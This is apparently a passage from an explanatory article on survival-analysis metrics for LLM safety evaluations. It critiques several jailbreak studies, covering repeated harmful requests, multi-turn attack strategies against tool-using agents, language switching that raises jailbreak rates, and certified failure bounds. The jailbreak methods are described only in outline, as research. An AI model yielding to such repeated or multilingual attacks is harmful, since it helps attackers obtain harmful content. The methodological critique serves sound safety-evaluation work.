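The second hour of a task might still be harder than the first. To check, researchers could build some tasks from unrelated parts, such as twelve separate bugs in one program, and shuffle the order. If the agent fixes the same bug less often when it comes last, the time already spent must matter. These tasks can't replace the others, because mistakes compound only when later steps depend on earlier ones, and here each bug can be fixed on its own.

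Researchers should also give every run the full assignment and stop it at the chosen checkpoint without warning, because an agent may behave differently if it knows when it will be stopped.

Even runs of the same task differ in their risk of failure, since an agent that chooses a bad design in the first ten minutes may be more likely to fail for the rest of the run. Researchers could save several runs at the one-hour checkpoint and continue each one many times. If the success rate differs widely between the saved runs, much of any fall in the hazard comes from badly started runs dropping out, not from the agent becoming more reliable as it works.

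## Which numbers should an evaluation report?

A researcher who has estimated a failure curve usually wants to sum it up in one or two numbers. Several summaries are in use, and they can rank the same two models in opposite ways. These are the results for models A (30% fail at turn 1, none later) and B (a hazard of 3.5% at every turn) from the first section:

| Summary | A, 10-turn test | B, 10-turn test | A, 40-turn test | B, 40-turn test |
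|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at the limit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Median turn of failure | none | none | none | 20 |
| Restricted mean survival time | 7.3 | 8.6 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Mean turn of failure, failures only | 1 | 5.2 | 1 | 15.9 |

### What each summary hides

Survival at a stated turn is the easiest number to understand, and it can be reported for any turn the test reached. But it doesn't show what happens before or after that turn, so A and B look the same at turn 10. Researchers should choose the turn before they see the results. Otherwise B's developer could make its model look good by reporting turn 1, and A's developer could do the same with turn 40.

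An evaluation can't report a median turn of failure if more than half of the conversations reach the turn limit without failing. Even when the median exists, it can hide early failures. For example, two models could both have a median of 20 even if one fails in 45% of conversations at turn 1 and the other never fails before turn 20.

The restricted mean survival time always exists up to the turn limit L. It is the area under the survival curve:

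S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1)

S(0) is 1, because no conversation has failed before it starts. A conversation that first fails at turn 4 counts as 4 in the average, and one that reaches the limit without failing counts as L. This sum includes the failing turn. SYCON Bench's Turn of Flip counts only the turns before the first failure, so the sum that matches it runs from S(1) to S(L). That sum is lower by 1 − S(L), which is 0.3 turns for both A and B in the 10-turn test.

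A study should report which version it uses and where its count starts. For instance, the marshmallow study's average of 16.47 steps probably counts agents that never claimed as waiting 19 steps, although the stated horizon is 20.

The restricted mean also depends heavily on the turn limit. B has a higher restricted mean than A over 10 turns but a lower one over 40. Rare failures also barely change the restricted mean. If one model fails in 0.1% of 20-turn conversations and another in 1%, with the failures spread evenly, both have a restricted mean between 19.9 and 20, although the second fails ten times as often.

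The mean turn of failure among failed conversations is the most misleading of these numbers, because it leaves out every conversation that went well. Extending the test from 10 to 40 turns raises B's mean from 5.2 to 15.9 without any change in the model. The mean can also drop when the model improves. Suppose B's developer removes every failure after turn 5. In a 10-turn test, the share of conversations that fail drops from 30% to 16%, but the mean turn of failure also drops, from 5.2 to 2.9, which makes the new version seem to break down sooner.

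A hazard ratio compares two models, so it means little without a baseline rate. A ratio of 2 could be a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% a turn or from 20% to 40%. When the hazards aren't proportional, the ratio also depends on the length of the test. For A compared with B, the Cox model's ratio is close to 1 over 10 turns, but it would be about 3 over 3 turns and 0.35 over 40. The result of the log-rank test, a common significance test for survival curves, also depends on test length. If two curves cross, researchers should show both curves and leave out the ratio.

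### Weighting the curve by real use

A developer who knows how long real chats last can combine several points on the curve into one failure rate. If w(L) is the share of chats that last L turns, then

share of chats that fail = sum over lengths L of w(L) × [1 − S(L)]

Suppose 80% of chats last 3 turns, 15% last 10 and 5% last 40. Model A fails in 30% of chats, whatever their length. For model B the calculation is:

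| Length | Share of chats | B's failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 turns | 80% | 10.1% | 8.1 points |
| 10 turns | 15% | 30.0% | 4.5 points |
| 40 turns | 5% | 76.0% | 3.8 points |
| All | 100% | | 16.4% |

B fails about half as often as A overall, though it is far worse at 40 turns. If all chats lasted either 3 or 40 turns, B would have the higher overall failure rate only if more than about 30% of them lasted 40 turns.

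A 10-turn test is sometimes enough for the developer to learn which model is better, without running a 40-turn test. By turn 10, B has failed in 30% of the longest chats. A conversation that has failed by turn 10 has also failed by turn 40, so B's 40-turn failure rate in these chats is between 30% and 100%. This puts its overall rate between 14.1% and 17.6%. Likewise, A's overall rate is between 30% and 33.5%. The ranges don't overlap, so B has the lower overall rate whatever happens after turn 10.

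The formula assumes that people who have long chats face the same hazards in the early turns as everyone else, which may not be true. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 40 turns may be in distress or trying to get around its safeguards. A developer with enough data should estimate a separate curve for each group and then weight the curves. Some chats also end because of a failure, so their length is a result of the failures being measured.

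The 16.4% average shouldn't replace the breakdown by length either. The 40-turn chats are 5% of the total but account for 23% of the failures, and they may involve the people whom a failure would hurt most.

### When nothing fails

Good models may produce no failures at all in a test. The Kaplan-Meier curve then stays at 100%, and Greenwood's formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. An exact calculation avoids this. If the true chance of failure by turn 20 is p, then n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

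p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 conversations of 20 turns all finish without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure by turn 20 is about 1%. This holds whatever the shape of the hazard, but it doesn't cover failures after turn 20.

To get a bound per turn or for longer conversations, the researcher has to assume something about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the 1% bound over 20 turns implies a bound of about 0.05% per turn and just under 10% by turn 200. If the hazard can rise, the test gives no bound for turn 200. A model with no risk up to turn 20 and a 5% hazard from turn 21 would pass all 300 conversations but fail in almost every 200-turn conversation.

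The same 6,000 turns could instead go into 30 conversations of 200 turns each. If all 30 are clean, the bound on failure by turn 200 is also just under 10%, but it needs no assumption about the hazard. The bound for short conversations is weaker, since 30 clean runs show only that the probability of failure by turn 20 is below 10%. A developer worried about long chats should still choose the 200-turn conversations.

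The 300 conversations also have to be independent. If they come from 30 prompts with ten runs each, and every run of a prompt tends to end the same way, the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. A test without failures can't show how similar the runs are, so it is safer to count prompts. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the judge would detect only half of the conversations that fail, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

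Some failures are too rare for this approach. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a well-aligned model that produces one unsafe response in a million. To show that a model's rate is below that, a tester would need about three million responses, all of them safe. Repeated responses to the same prompt also may not be independent. When a ChatGPT user asks for a new answer, it may depend on the earlier ones.

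### Counting tries instead of turns

Some researchers measure time to failure as the number of attempts an attacker needs to jailbreak a model, rather than the number of turns in one conversation. In a jailbreak, the model does something its safety training should have prevented.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, gave three small models 60 harmful requests. Each model received the same request, word for word, up to ten times or until a jailbreak:

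| Model | Requests still resisted after 5 tries | After 10 tries | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% | 6 |

The figures in the last column only make sense as medians among the requests that succeeded. They can't be medians of the survival curves, because 90% of the requests never succeeded against Llama, which therefore has no median, and Phi-3's median must lie between tries 6 and 10. The figures are level for Llama and Phi-3, although five times as many requests succeeded against Phi-3. According to a note to the published table, a dash marks rows where more than half of the requests never succeeded, but the only dash is in a row with no jailbreaks at all.

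Phi-3's hazard fell from an average of about 11% over the first five tries to about 3% over the next five, probably because the requests most likely to succeed dropped out first, as happens in any mixture of high and low risks. Topol instead describes the early tries as a window in which the safeguards weaken, and suggests that resetting the context might help. But its protocol starts from a fresh conversation and it treats the attacks as single-turn, so the model presumably had no memory of earlier tries that could weaken its safeguards or need resetting.

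Topol also suggests that a model like Phi-3, which fails often but has a quickly falling hazard, may suit brief, monitored use. That seems backwards, because a falling hazard means that the risk comes at the start of a conversation, so even brief users face most of it.

Phi-3 had 31 jailbreaks, far more than Llama's six or Qwen's four, but the smaller counts are less certain. The judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases and gave an inconclusive label in another 6.4%. Topol doesn't say how many of the disagreements were false alarms. Llama and Qwen each produced more than 500 replies, so a false-alarm rate of 1% could account for all of their recorded jailbreaks.

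### Restricted mean jailbreak discovery

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count attack strategies. Each strategy is a plan for a conversation of up to ten turns with an agent that can use tools, and an automated attacker tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task. If D(s) is the share of tasks with a jailbreak by strategy s, then

restricted mean jailbreak discovery = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

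The score is an average over tasks, in which a task counts as 10 if the first strategy works, 1 if only the tenth works, and 0 if none does, so a high score is bad. It can distinguish models with the same final success rate. For example, if half of the tasks succeed and the rest never do, the score is 5 when the successes all come at the first strategy and 0.5 when they all come at the tenth.

Because the score is an average, it can also be the same for models that behave very differently. A model that gives in on every task at the sixth strategy scores 5, the same as the model that never gives in on half the tasks.

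Talokar and colleagues tested five agents in English on 176 prompts. The first column below is D(10), which for DeepSeek and Claude is an average of two published subgroups. The second is a score out of 100 for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out.

| Agent | Jailbroken within ten strategies | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 61.8 |
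| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 32.3 |

The discovery score ranks the five in a similar order. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude depends on which event is counted. GPT-5.1 had about 50% more jailbreaks, but the two completed nearly the same amount of harmful work. All five are behind the leading systems of late 2026. The 176 prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks, so confidence intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow.

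All of these figures depend on the attacker as well as the model. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacker's components with weaker models, Qwen3-Next's average harm score across three languages fell from 69.7 to 58.8, mostly because the planning was worse. Discovery scores from different teams' attackers therefore can't be compared. Readers also can't convert a discovery score into risk per turn, because one strategy may last two turns or ten.

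Talokar and colleagues also used hazard ratios sensibly, comparing languages within each harmful task so that a hard task couldn't distort the result. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times that in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages.

They also report that 77% of the prompts led to a jailbreak of GPT-5.1 in at least one of seven languages, compared with 44% to 53% in any single language. They take this as a sign that attackers gain from switching languages. But the combined figure is based on up to 70 tries per prompt, and each single-language figure on up to ten. Running the English test seven times would show how much of the increase comes from the extra tries.

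### Certified bounds

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, report an interval for the failure rate instead of a single estimate. Their method, C3LLM, starts with a large set of questions related to a harmful goal and a rule for drawing random sequences of questions from that set. For each goal and rule, they sample 50 five-turn conversations, have GPT-4o judge whether each conversation produces a catastrophic response, and calculate an exact 95% confidence interval. They call the ends of this interval certified bounds.

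They used four rules and 68 goals, 40 of them about cybercrime. These results are for the cybercrime goals, under whichever rule gave each model the highest bounds. Each bound is the median over those goals.

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.8% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.5% | 46.7% |
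| Nova Premier | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The lower bounds are strong evidence against the weaker models, but the samples are too small for the upper bounds to be equally strong evidence for the safe ones. Under two of the four rules, Nova Premier's median interval for cybercrime is 0% to 7.1%, the same interval that zero failures in 50 conversations would give. The median also doesn't show the results for the worst goals, and up to half of all goals could have higher bounds.

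Calling the intervals "certified" overstates what the method can guarantee. Each interval applies to conversations drawn at random by one rule and assessed by one judge. Real attackers don't choose questions at random, and ordinary users ask different questions. The 95% confidence level also applies to each interval separately. Each model has 272 intervals, so up to about 14 could miss the true rate by chance, and a reader who picks out the most alarming interval is more likely to pick one of those.

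A C3LLM interval corresponds to one point on the survival curve, since it covers the share of conversations that have failed by turn 5. Wang and colleagues also varied the conversation length for one randomly chosen goal. The bounds generally rose with length for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude, and changed little for gpt-oss and for Mistral, which was already very unsafe in short conversations. A constant hazard would also produce such a rise.

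The same caution applies to their comparison with single questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound was more than five points above the single-question failure rate in 157 of 160 cybercrime tests. They conclude that single-question tests substantially underestimate risk, though they call the comparison rough. But if five questions each had an independent 20% chance of causing a failure, at least one would do so 67% of the time, even if the conversation itself had no effect.

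### A minimal report

A useful headline result is survival at each of two or three turns chosen in advance, plus the restricted mean if a single number is needed. Readers can check or recalculate these results if the study also reports the six items below. The example uses an invented test of 300 conversations, each from a different prompt.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The behaviour that counts as a failure, and whether later recovery matters | First reply that gives usable dosing instructions; later refusals don't cancel it |
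| Limit | The greatest number of turns, and any other reason a run can end | 20 turns; no run ended early for another reason |
| Numbers still at risk | How many conversations were intact and under observation at the start of several turns | 300 at turn 1, 272 at turn 10, 252 at turn 20 |
| Tester's behaviour | Who plays the user, whether the messages adapt to the replies, and how many fresh attempts each prompt gets | A simulated patient who rewords the request after each refusal; one attempt per prompt |
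| Judge error | Missed failures and false alarms against human labels, from early and late turns | Caught 184 of 200 unsafe replies; flagged 6 of 2,000 safe ones |
| Curve with intervals | S(t) at every turn, with 95% intervals that allow for shared prompts | S(1) = 98% (96–99%), S(10) = 90% (86–93%), S(20) = 83% (79–87%) |
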